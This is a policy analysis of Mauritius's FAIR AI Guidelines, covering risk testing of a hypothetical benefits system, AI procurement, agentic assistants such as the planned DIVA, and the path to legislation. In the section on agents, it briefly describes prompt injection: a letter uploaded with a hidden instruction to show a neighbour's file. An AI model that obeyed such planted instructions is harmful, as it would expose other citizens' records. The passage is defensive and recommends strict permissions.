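The guidelines class an irreversible decision about someone as unacceptable only if it lacks meaningful human involvement or a way to seek review, and a dangerous use only if it lacks adequate safeguards. An organisation could therefore add a token reviewer and move its system from unacceptable to high-risk, much as the bank moved its loan software from high to medium. The ministry partly anticipates this by writing that some uses may be unacceptable regardless of the level of oversight, but it doesn't specify which ones.

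## April 2026: what the Guidelines ask at each stage of an AI system's life

An organisation that knows its system's risk tier knows roughly how careful to be, but it still has to work out what to do. The FAIR Guidelines, from the Ministry of Information Technology, Communication and Innovation, describe good practice at each of the six stages of the AI lifecycle and add duties that apply throughout, such as assigning responsibility and keeping records. The advice is sensible and covers most of what could go wrong. Its main weakness is that an organisation can follow all of it and still not know whether its system is good enough to use.

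To see why, suppose a government benefits office handles applications for a payment to people on low incomes. It builds software that compares each application with other official records and recommends accepting or rejecting it, and an officer makes the final decision. The ministry lists systems that influence eligibility for social benefits as high-risk, so its strictest expectations apply. The office and all figures about it are invented.

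### Conception and design: does the office need AI?

At the design stage, the office decides what the system is for, where staff will use it and whom it could affect. The ministry also asks organisations to consider whether AI is an appropriate solution. That question is easiest to ask at this stage, because the office hasn't yet spent much money or promised anyone a launch date.

Much of a benefit decision is arithmetic. If a household's income must be below a limit, ordinary software can compare the two numbers, and anyone can check the result. AI is more useful for messier work, such as reading scanned letters or estimating whether an applicant has left out income, and the office could use it for that work only.

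It also has to decide which mistakes the system can make. If the software could only recommend approval, and passed every doubtful application to an officer without a recommendation, it could never recommend rejecting an eligible person, but some applicants would wait longer. The office in this example wants to clear its backlog quickly, so it lets the software recommend rejections too.

A page or two would be enough to record the purpose, the alternatives the office considered, the foreseeable risks and the person who approved the project. Offices often state a purpose too vague to test the system against, such as "modernising the service". A much better purpose would be to "decide most applications within ten days, without rejecting more eligible people than officers do now".

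### Data collection and preparation: few files from Rodrigues

The office trains the software on its own past decisions. At this stage the ministry asks organisations to pay attention to the data's quality and security, the lawful basis for using it, and whether it represents the people concerned. It also asks them to document known gaps.

Rodrigues, a smaller island that belongs to Mauritius, lies about 560 kilometres to the east and has less than 4% of the country's population, so the training data would include few files from there. Suppose many applicants on Rodrigues live from fishing or farming and have no payslips. If a missing payslip on the main island often means that an applicant is hiding a job, the software may learn to treat it as a warning sign. It could then wrongly flag an applicant on Rodrigues who has no payslip because they catch octopus for a living.

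Past decisions are also an imperfect guide to who was really eligible. If officers used to be too strict with Rodriguans, the software would learn to be too strict with them as well. The ministry asks organisations to consider whether historical inequalities in the data need correcting. It doesn't suggest a method, but the office could ask experienced officers to decide a sample of old files again without seeing the original outcome.

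The ministry asks for more than the law does by expecting organisations to consider whether a lawful use of data is also appropriate and proportionate. Under the Data Protection Act's need-to-know exemption, the office could probably get tax and health records from other departments fairly easily. The office might conclude, however, that it needs applicants' incomes but not their medical histories.

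The record for this stage should include each dataset's source, the years it covers and the number of files from each island. Without that count, the office might learn about the shortage of Rodriguan files only after eligible people had lost money.

### Development and testing: an average that hides an island

Before the launch, the office tests the software on 10,000 past applications from people who were eligible. Experienced officers have checked every file, so the office knows that each rejection by the software is a mistake.

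| Illustrative test results | Eligible applicants | Wrongly rejected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main island | 9,000 | 180 | 2% |
| Rodrigues | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |
| Both islands | 10,000 | 240 | 2.4% |

The overall rate is close to the main island's because nine out of ten applicants in the test live there (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 6% = 2.4%). A manager who saw only the total might approve the launch without noticing that the software is three times as likely to reject an eligible person on Rodrigues. At the main island's rate, it would have rejected 20 people on Rodrigues instead of 60.

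Researchers call this kind of comparison a *disaggregated evaluation*. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2021), which draws on interviews and workshops with 33 AI practitioners at three technology companies, describes it as a way to uncover performance gaps between demographic groups. The ministry lists much the same thing, "assessing performance across relevant groups or scenarios", as good practice. An office that followed this advice in good faith could still miss the gap.

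One reason is that the ministry doesn't explain which groups are relevant. The office might compare men with women and younger applicants with older ones, find no difference, and never think of comparing the islands. The word "or" also allows the office to test a few scenarios, such as an unusually busy month, and skip comparing groups altogether.

The ministry doesn't choose a metric either, and the choice can decide whether the system passes. The table uses the share of eligible people whom the software rejects. The office could instead compare acceptance rates, which are 98% on the main island and 94% on Rodrigues. Under a rule of thumb from American employment law, a group's selection rate is concerning if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The Rodriguan rate is about 96% of the main island's, so the software would pass easily. The gap looks trivial when measured by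 acceptance rates, although both metrics are based on the same 240 mistakes.

The office also needs enough files from Rodrigues, though the ministry doesn't mention sample sizes. With only 50, it would expect three wrongful rejections at a rate of 6% and one at a rate of 2%. If the true rate were 2%, it would still see three or more about 8% of the time by chance, so the test wouldn't reliably distinguish the two rates. A random sample of 1,000 people from the whole country would include fewer than 40 Rodriguans, so the office has to add more deliberately, as it did here.

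Finally, somebody has to decide whether a 6% error rate is too high. The ministry expects "more rigorous validation" of higher-risk systems but doesn't set a limit. A single national limit would make little sense, because a 6% error rate is harmless in software that recommends library books and serious in software that decides who can afford food. But the ministry could have asked organisations to set their own limits before testing. Otherwise managers can choose a limit the system meets after seeing the results.

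The office could reduce the gap by accepting other proof of income, training the software on more files from Rodrigues, or having officers decide every Rodriguan application without the software. Treating the islands differently would fit the ministry's idea of fairness, which does not require identical treatment. The office could also make the software more lenient everywhere, but then more ineligible people would get the benefit. Whatever it changes, it should test again on new files, because the software will probably do better on the files used to improve it.

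The test record should contain the results for each group, the known limitations and the reasons for going ahead.

### Deployment and use: what the officers know

When an organisation starts using a system, the ministry wants users to understand the system's role and know who can intervene. Safeguards should be active, and the organisation should treat the people affected fairly and transparently.

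Suppose the benefits office launches the software without fixing the gap and relies on its officers to catch the mistakes. If they catch half of the wrongful rejections on each island, the rates fall to 1% and 3%. That helps many people, but an eligible Rodriguan is still three times as likely to be wrongly rejected. To bring the rate on Rodrigues down to 2%, the officers would have to catch two-thirds of the mistakes there.

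They would have a better chance if the office told them about the payslips. A general warning that the software can be wrong wouldn't help much, because it would give an officer no reason to recheck a particular file. The office should also tell applicants that it uses AI and whether an officer makes the final decision.

It should record the date of the launch, the version of the software, who approved it and what training the officers had. Failure at this stage could be mistaken for success, because the backlog would shrink and officers would agree with nearly every recommendation.

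### Monitoring and adaptation: people who don't complain

The ministry asks organisations to keep tracking a system's outcomes once it is in use, because conditions can change, and to intervene where necessary. For example, a cyclone on Rodrigues could destroy many families' papers. Software that counts missing papers against people applying for financial aid would then reject more of them when they most needed the money.

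Wrongful rejections are hard to monitor because the office doesn't know which rejections were wrong. Complaints are an unreliable measure because people who live far from the nearest office may give up instead of complaining. A small number of complaints from Rodrigues could mean that the software works well there or that people have stopped trying. Having officers decide a random sample of applications from each island again, without seeing the first result, would be more reliable.

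If they find a gap, the office must return to the data and retest the software. The ministry recognises that not all systems go through the stages in order.

The ministry wants organisations to monitor high-impact systems more often than others but doesn't say how often, so an office that checked its software once every five years could still claim to be monitoring it.

The ministry also writes that monitoring should "support learning, not blame". This is good advice for officers, who will report more mistakes if they don't expect to be punished for them. It fits less well with accountability, because a director who knew about the 6% rate and ignored it for a year would deserve some blame.

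### Decommissioning or withdrawal: going back to paper

The ministry gives four reasons for withdrawing a system: it no longer serves its purpose, the organisation can no longer control the risks, the law or policy has changed, or a better alternative exists. The benefits office might drop its software because a simpler application form makes it unnecessary, or because every attempt to fix the gap between the islands has failed.

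The ministry asks organisations to ensure continuity when withdrawing an AI system affects a service. This could be difficult after a few years, because some officers would have moved to other jobs and the rest might be out of practice at judging applications on their own. The office could prepare by occasionally working without the software for a week. Otherwise, managers might keep a system they knew to be faulty because they no longer had any other way to pay people.

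The office also has to decide what to do with the data. The ministry asks only that organisations manage it "appropriately". Data protection is a reason to delete applicants' records, but someone the office rejected last month may still want to appeal. A reasonable compromise would be to delete the training data early and keep records of individual decisions until the time for appeals has passed.

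The final record should explain why the office withdrew the system and list everyone who received its results. If a fraud team copied the software's recommendations into its own files, a wrongful rejection could count against an applicant long after the office switched the software off.

### Someone who can switch it off

Some of the ministry's expectations apply at all six stages, beginning with clear responsibility for every system. An organisation may assign oversight to a role instead of a named individual, so that the responsibility remains assigned if someone resigns. The role should still be specific, because if "the digital team" is responsible for the benefits software, each member can assume that a colleague is dealing with a problem. The organisation should also review these arrangements whenever the system's purpose, scope or behaviour changes.

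Whoever oversees a system should have the power to suspend it where necessary. The ministry says a person can oversee a system by reviewing its recommendations, approving its actions before they take effect, or supervising its behaviour as a whole.

The benefits office needs both officers who can overrule a recommendation and a manager who can stop the whole system. An officer who reviews a single file sees a fisherman without payslips and may find the rejection reasonable. Only someone who compares the totals for both islands can see that the software rejects too many people on Rodrigues.

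The manager's job is probably harder. If the head of claims has a target for clearing the backlog, switching off the software means missing it. The ministry asks organisations to give overseers "institutional backing", but it doesn't discuss conflicts of interest like this one. Giving someone without such a target the power to suspend the software would help.

The ministry also wants organisations to be able to record and review cases where a person overrules a medium-risk or high-risk system. If these records showed that officers overruled the software far more often on Rodrigues than on the main island, the office would have a reason to investigate before its next round of checks.

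### A letter that a fisherman can answer

Suppose a fisherman in Port Mathurin, the main town on Rodrigues, receives a rejection letter stating that the office found no employer's record of his income from March to May. He can reply that he works for himself and send his sales receipts. If the letter stated only that he did not meet the criteria, he would have nothing to dispute.

In higher-impact cases, the ministry wants explanations to be good enough to support "review, challenge and correction". An organisation does not have to publish its source code, but it should be able to identify the main factors behind a result and describe them in terms the affected person understands.

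The ministry accepts that technical complexity, intellectual property or security may limit what an organisation can explain. The benefits office wrote its own software, so it could hardly cite a vendor's trade secrets. It might reasonably withhold how it detects fraud, but it could tell the fisherman that his file is missing a payslip without revealing much about its methods.

When he appeals, the reviewer needs records. The ministry expects organisations to be able to trace the data sources and the version of the model, and to reconstruct how the system reached a decision where this is required. It suggests keeping:

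- the system's purpose and intended use
- risk assessments and test results
- oversight arrangements
- incidents, complaints and corrections
- significant updates

If the office had kept only the final decision, the reviewer could decide the fisherman's case again but couldn't tell whether the software or the officer had made the mistake. The ministry provides no template and doesn't say how long to keep records, so two departments could follow its advice and still keep records that an auditor couldn't compare.

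### One complaint or forty

The reviewer finds that the fisherman was eligible. The mistake might be isolated, or the software might be making the same mistake with other people. The ministry asks organisations to set up processes to identify and respond to incidents, to take corrective action, and to suspend or withdraw a system if necessary.

The Guidelines don't define an incident. A crash clearly counts, but staff may not see an incident when software runs smoothly and rejects the wrong people. The Guidelines call for a "timely" response without giving a deadline, and they don't ask organisations to inform a regulator or the people affected. Under the Data Protection Act, organisations should normally report breaches of personal data to the Commissioner within 72 hours, but a wrongful rejection is not normally a data breach, so that deadline wouldn't apply.

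Other countries have not solved this problem either. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) discussed AI incidents with more than 400 participants in May 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) covers gaps in preparedness and response. The agency still has to update its general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents, and it lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work. The benefits office would therefore have to write much of its own procedure.

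The ministry also wants "mechanisms for review, challenge and redress", especially when AI influences decisions about people. It doesn't specify who should review a decision, how long the review may take or what the remedy should be. For the fisherman, redress would presumably mean getting the benefit and the payments he missed. The Guidelines don't entitle him to either, so if the office refused, he would have to rely on the benefit's own rules or on administrative law.

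People who never complained are harder to help. If the office had recorded the reason for each rejection, it could find everyone whom the software marked down for missing payslips and reopen their files. Otherwise, it could only recheck every rejection or wait for more complaints. The ministry's call for corrective action could include a search for these people, but it doesn't mention one. Including it would have been useful, because people who don't know that software made a mistake can't ask anyone to correct it.

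### What the office could borrow from NIST

The ministry leaves practical tools to its planned AI Playbook. In the meantime, organisations could fill many of the gaps with existing standards. The ministry refers to international best practice but doesn't recommend a particular standard.

NIST's framework is probably the easiest place to start because it is free and voluntary. It divides the work into four functions: *govern* (set up responsibilities and policies), *map* (understand the context and the risks), *measure* (test and track the risks) and *manage* (act on the results). A companion playbook suggests actions for each function. Those for *measure* are the most useful to the benefits office, and the right-hand column below shows how the office might apply them.

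| Gap in the Guidelines | What NIST suggests | What the office could do (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Which groups to compare | Break results down by region, age, gender, ethnicity and other characteristics | Report the two islands separately |
| Which metric to use | Record the reasons for choosing a metric, and the metrics considered but not used | Use wrongful rejections, and explain why acceptance rates are misleading |
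| What counts as a failure | Define acceptable limits, such as for the distribution of errors, and what to do beyond them | Postpone the launch if either island's rate is above 3% |
| When to check again | Decide on a suitable interval | Recheck a sample every three months |
| Who should check | Involve people who did not develop the system | Ask auditors from another department |

With these rules, the office would have caught the problem before the launch, since 6% is well over its limit. NIST also suggests that organisations document any risk they decide not to measure and explain why, which would make it harder for the office to leave out Rodrigues without saying so.

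NIST does not set the 3% limit or the three-month interval. The office chose both, and a less careful office could choose 10% and three years. NIST also invites organisations to use as many or as few of the playbook's suggestions as they like. An office that wanted to avoid an awkward comparison could skip it and still say that it used NIST's framework. A Mauritian regulator would have to make some of the suggestions compulsory to prevent this.

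Version 1.0 of the framework, released on 26 January 2023, is still current, but NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page states that a revision is under way. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. The playbook will change after the framework does, so its advice to compare results by race and gender could be removed or weakened, although comparing regions seems less controversial. A Mauritian organisation that relies on this advice should keep a copy and record which version it used.

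Newer American documents may also be harder to find. Dickey reports in *AI by any other name?* that a presidential order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The "SI" in the workshop report's title means AI.

### What a certificate would prove

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for an organisation's *AI management system*, meaning its policies and procedures for governing its use of AI. It follows a cycle called Plan-Do-Check-Act, in which the organisation sets objectives, carries them out, checks the results and corrects what went wrong. According to ISO (2023), organisations of any size can use it, including public bodies. The first edition, from December 2023, is still current.

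Europe adopted ISO/IEC 42001 in March 2026 as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. Standards.ie's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) shows that this is the 2023 standard under a European number, so Mauritian organisations that already have the 2023 edition don't need to replace it.

The standard would be most useful for the duties that apply at all six stages. To follow it, the benefits office would have to assign responsibilities, review its procedures regularly and correct failures, and outside auditors could check whether it did. This would be much better than general advice to keep records "as relevant".

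It would be less useful for finding the gap between the islands. ISO describes the standard as a way to manage AI across an organisation, not to examine specific applications in detail. The benefits office could have an excellent procedure for approving test results and still approve a test that reported only the 2.4% average. A certificate would be good evidence that the office manages AI in an organised way, but weak evidence that its software treats Rodriguans fairly.

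The standard costs 225 Swiss francs, a small expense for a ministry or a bank. The staff time needed to apply it would cost far more, and a firm with five employees would probably do better to start with a few of NIST's suggestions. ISO also sells a 2025 companion standard, ISO/IEC 42005, on assessing the impact of AI systems. For an office that wants more structure for its risk assessment, this may be the closest substitute for the template the ministry hasn't provided.

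## April 2026: buying AI from vendors and using general-purpose models

Most organisations in Mauritius will use software that somebody else wrote, unlike the invented benefits office, which could retrain its software because it had written it. The Ministry of Information Technology, Communication and Innovation therefore included chapters in the FAIR Guidelines on buying AI and on general-purpose models. The chapter on buying is practical but offers little to a small customer whose supplier refuses to negotiate. The chapter on general-purpose models works reasonably well for chatbots but not for *agents*, AI systems that take actions on their own.

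### Three ways in

The ministry expects outside AI to reach organisations when they buy it from a vendor, when a vendor builds it into a platform they already use, or when a contractor uses it to deliver an outsourced service.

Only the first involves an obvious decision to buy AI. A hotel that has used the same booking software for ten years may find that the software now drafts replies to guests. The hotel didn't check the AI because it never made a decision to buy it. The ministry asks organisations to watch for changes from updates and new features, but a hotel would find this easier if it first listed all its software and asked each supplier which products contain AI.

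The ministry warns that weak purchasing can undermine accountability however good an organisation's principles are. One reason is that buyers have the most influence just before they sign. A year later, they have trained their staff on the product and moved their data into it, and the vendor knows that leaving would be expensive.

### The buyer stays responsible

The chapter's main rule is that buying an AI system "does not transfer responsibility for its use or impact". The deployer still has to follow the FAIR principles, understand how the system is supposed to work, oversee its use and deal with any harm. The ministry adds that organisations should not use contracts to shift this responsibility.

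Suppose a small private clinic buys foreign software that drafts the doctor's notes from audio of consultations. The software leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy, and another doctor later prescribes penicillin. Under the Guidelines, the clinic can't tell the patient to complain to the vendor. It could presumably still recover its losses from the vendor, since that wouldn't change what it owes the patient.

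The rule puts most of the burden on buyers, who know less about the product than vendors do. The ministry asks vendors to act responsibly when they supply AI, but nearly all the specific expectations in the chapter apply to buyers. This makes sense because Mauritian regulators can reach a clinic in Curepipe much more easily than a software company in California, and a clinic that expects to answer for mistakes will choose its software more carefully. But the rule works only if the clinic can get the information it needs about the software.

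### Questions before signing

Before buying, an organisation should carry out *due diligence*, which means checking the product and the vendor. The checks should be more structured for higher-risk systems. The ministry lists topics but no questions, so the right-hand column shows what the clinic might ask.

| What the ministry suggests considering | What the clinic could ask (illustrative) |
|---|---|
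| Purpose and limitations | Did you design this for medical notes or for business meetings? |
| Data sources and handling | Where do the recordings go, and do you train models on them? |
| Oversight | Can the doctor correct a note before it enters the patient's file? |
| Known risks and biases | How often does the software mishear Mauritian Creole? |
| The vendor's capacity to be transparent | Who will answer our questions if a patient complains? |
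| Updates | Will you tell us before you change the model? |

The ministry wants "practical transparency", such as a meaningful description of the system's inputs and behaviour and enough documentation for an audit. It isn't asking for source code, which would be of little use to a clinic. A vendor worried about trade secrets could let an auditor see test results in confidence.

The question about Creole may be the most important one for this clinic. Many Mauritians switch between Creole, French and English within a conversation, so an accuracy figure from American hospitals would be weak evidence. The clinic could have its own staff act out 50 consultations, record them and count the errors in the notes. This would take a few days' work and wouldn't require the vendor's help.

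### Contract terms and later updates

The ministry suggests that contracts may cover five subjects. It doesn't supply model clauses, and a clause without a deadline or a remedy would be easy for a vendor to satisfy on paper. For the clinic, useful versions might be:

- *Oversight and support*: the vendor names a contact who can switch off a faulty feature.
- *Transparency and cooperation*: if a patient complains, the vendor hands over the recording and the original draft within a week.
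- *Incident reporting and remediation*: the vendor tells the clinic within three days if it learns that the software is dropping words, and corrects the fault.
- *Updates*: the clinic gets 30 days' notice of a new model and can keep the old one while it runs tests.
- *Termination*: the clinic can leave without a fee if the vendor can't fix a safety problem, and gets its records back in a format that other software can read.

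The ministry expects organisations to monitor the system after buying it, review whether it still meets their expectations and contact the vendor about problems. Updates deserve the most attention because the clinic's tests apply only to the version it tested. If the clinic keeps its 50 recordings, it can run them again after each update and compare the results.

Public bodies have additional responsibilities because they spend public money and their decisions affect citizens. The government could help them by adding AI clauses to its standard tender documents. *Budget Highlights 2026/2027* (2026), the Mauritius Chamber of Commerce and Industry (MCCI) summary of the June 2026 Budget, lists procurement measures that include a new method for adjusting prices in those documents and stricter proof of local production for small firms that want preference. None of these measures mentions AI, which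 looks like a missed opportunity because the government was going to revise the documents anyway.

### When the vendor won't negotiate

A large foreign provider will probably offer the clinic only its standard terms. The ministry recognises that buyers have limited capacity, but it doesn't say what they should do if a vendor refuses to answer questions or change a contract.

The clinic can still decide how it uses the product without the vendor's permission. If the clinic can't find out how often the software makes mistakes, it could use the software for appointment reminders but not for medical notes. It could also require doctors to approve each note, keep its own copies and have a way of working without the software. The Financial Services Commission gives insurers similar advice about systems they can't inspect.

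Comparing standard terms is also worthwhile, because providers often give business customers better privacy terms than they give the public. A local reseller might agree to additional terms, but it can't promise 30 days' notice of an update if the provider gives it no notice.

Buying together would help more. Twenty clinics, or the whole public health service, could ask for one set of terms and share the cost of testing. Even then, Mauritius would be a minor customer for the largest AI companies, so this would probably work better with specialised medical vendors. If nothing else works, the clinic can decide not to buy. The ministry could have stated plainly that, for a high-risk use, a vendor's refusal to provide basic information is reason enough not to buy.

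Quebec, which has more than seven times the population of Mauritius, is still working on these problems. *Inventaire des questions juridiques liées à l'intelligence artificielle dans les marchés publics* (Larouche and Lunardi, 2026) lists legal questions that AI raises in public purchasing there, including dependence on suppliers, monitoring and maintenance, and describes such questions as complex and still poorly documented.

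According to MCCI, the government plans in the Budget to let public bodies directly hire qualified experts from the Mauritian diaspora for specialised services. This could strengthen the state's position with vendors, because a ministry could hire a Mauritian engineer abroad who knows how to test their claims. The Budget also makes foreign software suppliers liable to Mauritian income tax, which some may pass on to their customers.

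### Generative, foundation and agentic systems

The ministry discusses three kinds of AI together without defining any of them. The usual meanings are:

- A *foundation model* is a large model, trained on a very wide range of data, that companies can adapt to many different tasks.
- *Generative AI* produces new content, such as text, images or computer code.
- *Agentic AI* pursues a goal through a series of actions, using tools such as email, databases or payment systems, with limited human involvement. A system of this kind is an agent.

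One product can be all three. The clinic's software is generative because it writes notes, and it probably runs on a foundation model. It would also be agentic if it ordered the blood tests the doctor mentioned.

The ministry notes that these systems are general-purpose, depend on huge datasets and give probabilistic outputs, which means that the same question can get different answers. One correct answer therefore proves little, and a buyer should ask an important question many times, though the ministry doesn't say so explicitly. Because the same subscription can help a receptionist design a poster and a doctor choose a treatment, a clinic has to assign a risk tier to each use rather than to the product.

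Organisations should consider six issues when they use these systems:

- accuracy and reliability
- misleading, fabricated or harmful content
- intellectual property
- openness about which content AI produced
- human oversight
- existing legal and ethical obligations

Internal productivity tools and creative experiments may need few formal controls. The ministry wants stronger safeguards for uses that affect people's rights, access to services, public information or institutional decisions. It advises organisations against using a system for high-impact purposes if they don't adequately understand its limitations. Whoever uses the output remains responsible for it.

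This is decent advice for a chatbot that answers questions, but it covers agents less well. Four of the six issues are mainly about what a system writes, and an agent can do harm through its actions even if it writes nothing false.

### Two systems called DIVA

The government's largest planned use of generative AI is probably DIVA, the Digital Interactive Virtual Assistant. The Strategy describes it as the "default channel" for dealing with citizens and a "24/7 companion of every Mauritian", present in every government mobile service. Those services are coming together in the KOREK! application.

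The version online is a prototype, a demonstration chatbot that answers questions about the policy documents. The Mauritius AI Unit publicly explains that before a question reaches Anthropic's model, a program on the network of Cloudflare, an American internet company, checks the message for attacks and limits how many questions a user can send. The AI Unit doesn't describe any connection to citizens' records, so a bad answer might misinform someone about government policy but shouldn't affect their pension.

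The AI Unit states that the official DIVA "is being procured separately" under the Digital Service Assistant project. Its notice is undated, and later statements don't make clear how far the purchase has progressed. Lawyard's *Mauritius Charts Ambitious Digital Future* reports that under the June 2026 Budget the government will "enhance" the DIVA platform, which suggests that a platform already exists, though the wording may just be loose. On 31 August, Avinash Ramtohul was still describing a plan, telling the Mauritius Times that DIVA "is intended progressively to become" a round-the-clock interface between citizens and the government.

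No tender notice, contract award or launch date has been found, so it is unclear whether the government had chosen a supplier by December 2026 or which company's model the official DIVA will use. The prototype's use of Anthropic is not evidence that Anthropic will supply the official system.

Besides DIVA, the Budget provides for a multilingual chatbot on the National Electronic Licensing System and, according to *A future-ready Mauritius* (Seeboo, 2026), a similar tool at the Financial Services Commission. If each body negotiates alone, the government will lose some of the bargaining power it would have as a single customer.

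### If DIVA could act

The procurement chapter would be a good starting point for the DIVA contract. The chapter on generative and agentic AI would be enough only if DIVA just answered questions. The word "companion" suggests it will do more, and agents in late 2026 can carry out long tasks without a person approving each step. The government hasn't published a list of what DIVA will be allowed to do, so the stages below are hypothetical.

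| What DIVA does | What could go wrong | A sensible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a question about pensions | It gives the wrong qualifying age | Link every answer to the official rule |
| Fills in an application | It enters the wrong income | Show the applicant the form before sending it |
| Sends the application or pays a fee | It pays twice | Ask for confirmation, cap payments and allow refunds |
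| Acts on changes in a person's records | It cancels a benefit after misreading a record | Leave the decision to an officer |

Other parts of the Guidelines help with the lower rows. Autonomy and reversibility are among the five risk factors, greater autonomy triggers closer attention, and the ministry mentions human approval before a system acts as one form of oversight. A careful department could work out most of these limits from that material, but one that relied on the chapter on agents could check that DIVA's answers were accurate and then give it access to the payment system.

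The most important omission is *permissions*, meaning which records an agent can open, what it can change and how much it can spend. These matter because of *prompt injection*, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that the AI will read. For example, a person could upload a letter to DIVA with an invisible instruction to display a neighbour's file. The AI Unit's prototype screens messages for such attacks, but screening can miss some. It would be much safer if DIVA could open only the records of the person it was helping, because it then could not display the neighbour's file even if it followed the hidden instruction.

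Human approval also becomes less useful as agents do more. An officer who has to approve 400 small steps a day will soon approve them without reading. The division of tasks that Gleb Tsipursky proposed in the Mauritius Times would help. DIVA could look up opening hours without approval, but the citizen would have to confirm a payment and an officer would have to decide on a benefit. The officer would have fewer approvals and more time for each.

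It is also unclear who would be responsible if DIVA sent a false statement in a citizen's name. The ministry writes that "organisations and individuals" remain responsible for how they use these systems. A department could read this as making a pensioner responsible for an income figure that the government's own assistant entered. The fairer reading is that the department, as the deployer, should answer for DIVA's mistakes, but it would help if the ministry confirmed this.

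For these reasons, the general considerations are not enough for agents. The ministry wanted to avoid "premature or overly rigid responses", which was reasonable when few organisations used agents. A short supplement on permissions, spending limits, records of actions and emergency shutdown would now be neither premature nor rigid. The ministry designed the Guidelines to be revisable.

### If the supplier has to stop

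Even a well-designed assistant stops working if its supplier withdraws the model. The supplier might retire an old model for commercial reasons, or its own government might order it to stop supplying foreign customers.

If the official DIVA depended on a single model and this happened, the default channel for every mobile service could fail at once. If a foreign government had ordered it, no contract with the Mauritian government could make the supplier disobey.

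The ministry comes closest to addressing this problem in a passage on data that crosses borders. It says organisations should follow the legal limits on transfers, make sure that "appropriate safeguards and protections travel with the data", and consider "dependency, oversight, accountability and jurisdiction". *Jurisdiction* here means which country's courts and officials have power over the supplier. It matters even if no personal data leaves Mauritius, because a foreign government could interrupt the service.

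The passage includes no advice for organisations on handling dependency. The suggested contract terms include termination "where risks cannot be managed", which would help a buyer who wants to leave, but they don't mention what happens if a supplier has to stop supplying. The advice on retiring a system includes maintaining continuity, but organisations usually plan a retirement, and a government order could come with very little warning.

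The government could keep a second model ready. The Strategy treats "vendor-neutral" government systems as good practice, and DIVA could follow it by keeping its instructions, documents and test questions separate from any one company's model. The government would need to test the replacement before an emergency, because it might be worse at Creole or handle forms differently.

Another option is an *open-weight* model, which users can download and run on their own computers. A foreign government could restrict later versions, but it would find it hard to switch off a copy already running in Mauritius. The best open-weight models are somewhat weaker than the best closed ones, but they may be good enough for tasks such as explaining how to renew a driving licence. The planned sovereign cloud could host such a model. The cloud alone wouldn't be enough, because an assistant on Mauritian servers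 that sent each question to a closed model abroad would still fail if access to that model were cut off.

Ramtohul writes in his foreword to the Strategy that Mauritius "chooses not to be programmed by external forces", but the government is seeking more foreign suppliers. Seeboo reports that it is talking to leading American and European companies about AI infrastructure and services, while Prime Minister Ramgoolam promises to keep "firm oversight and control". On 6 October, Mauritius Telecom and Amazon Web Services held a workshop on cloud computing, data and AI, aimed at state-owned companies and attended by more than 125 delegates (allAfrica). Later that month, the state-owned State Informatics Limited signed a memorandum of understanding with the Indian technology company TCS (AfriqueITNews, *Maurice : State Informatics Limited s'associe au géant indien TCS*, 2026).

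These ties are compatible with Ramtohul's aim, since a small country can't build everything itself. But having suppliers in several countries doesn't automatically make a service safer. If one company provided DIVA's servers, another its model and a third its maintenance, losing any of them could stop the service. The government needs a substitute for each essential part, and it could test the substitutes by switching off the main model for a day before DIVA's launch.

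## April 2026: guidelines first and legislation later

The Ministry of Information Technology, Communication and Innovation writes that the FAIR Guidelines "do not create legal obligations", so a ministry that buys an AI system without asking the vendor any questions is ignoring them but isn't breaking a rule. The IT ministry hopes that regulators, purchasing officials and Parliament will later turn parts of the Guidelines into binding rules. Starting with guidance is reasonable for a country with few AI specialists. The plan's weakness is that the ministry set no date for these rules, and its only test for new legislation is that "risk, scale or societal impact" should justify it.

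### How a guideline could become a rule

The ministry lists several routes from guidance to binding rules, which differ in who has to act and what happens to an organisation that doesn't comply. The table applies each route to one example, the advice to test a system on different groups of people.

| Route | Who acts | What would change (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative instruction | The government | Civil servants would have to run the test before using a system |
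| Purchasing standard or contract | A public body | A vendor would have to provide results for each group or lose the sale |
| Sector code | A regulator | A bank would have to explain to its supervisor why it skipped the test |
| Legislation | Parliament | A court or regulator could penalise any organisation the law covered |

The first two are the quickest, because the government can instruct its own staff and choose its own contract terms. A sector code takes longer and may still be voluntary, like the Financial Services Commission's AI principles.

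The ministry also writes that "not all elements of FAIR are intended to become binding". It distinguishes "foundational principles" from mechanisms that depend on context, but doesn't sort its own advice into the two groups. The elements best suited to becoming binding are probably those an inspector can check, such as naming the person responsible for a system or telling people that an organisation uses AI. Advice to consider long-term effects would be much harder to enforce. Words such as "appropriate" and "proportionate", which the ministry uses throughout, would need more precise definitions before anyone could fairly be fined over them.

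Courts could give the Guidelines some force without any new rule. The ministry calls them a reference point for "policymakers, regulators, institutions and the courts". Under the Mauritian Civil Code, people who cause damage through fault or negligence have to pay for it. A judge deciding whether a clinic was careless might look at the Guidelines to see what a careful clinic would have done. The clinic's duty would come from the Code, but ignoring the Guidelines could weaken its defence.

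The ministry can revise the Guidelines at any time. If a contract required a vendor to "comply with the FAIR Guidelines", a later revision could change the vendor's duties without its agreement. A contract should therefore name a version or, better still, copy out the duties that matter.

### Checking TechCabal's claims

TechCabal calls ethics "mandatory, not optional" in its headline, but further down it describes the Guidelines as "currently non-binding" and reports that there are no fines, "at least not yet". A generous reader could take the headline as a prediction, but TechCabal also presents several specific requirements as current policy, and most of them are in neither document.

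| TechCabal's claim | What the two documents contain | Possible origin |
|---|---|---|
| Fintech and gaming systems must undergo bias audits | Advice to test for bias, with no compulsory audit | The Financial Services Commission's voluntary principles |
| Foreign providers must designate local representatives | Nothing similar | A private proposal for an AI Act |
| AI must not discriminate by income, gender, ethnicity or geography | General wording on "unjustified bias" and "prohibited grounds", without this list | Unclear |
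| The authors warn of a "digital divide 2.0" | Concern about unequal access, but not this phrase | Unclear |
| Tax credits and grants encourage adoption | Tax benefits for foreign experts, a proposed fund and computing credits | The 2018 strategy |
| A council with international experts oversees projects and measures their impact | A coordinating council, with no list of members | The 2018 strategy |

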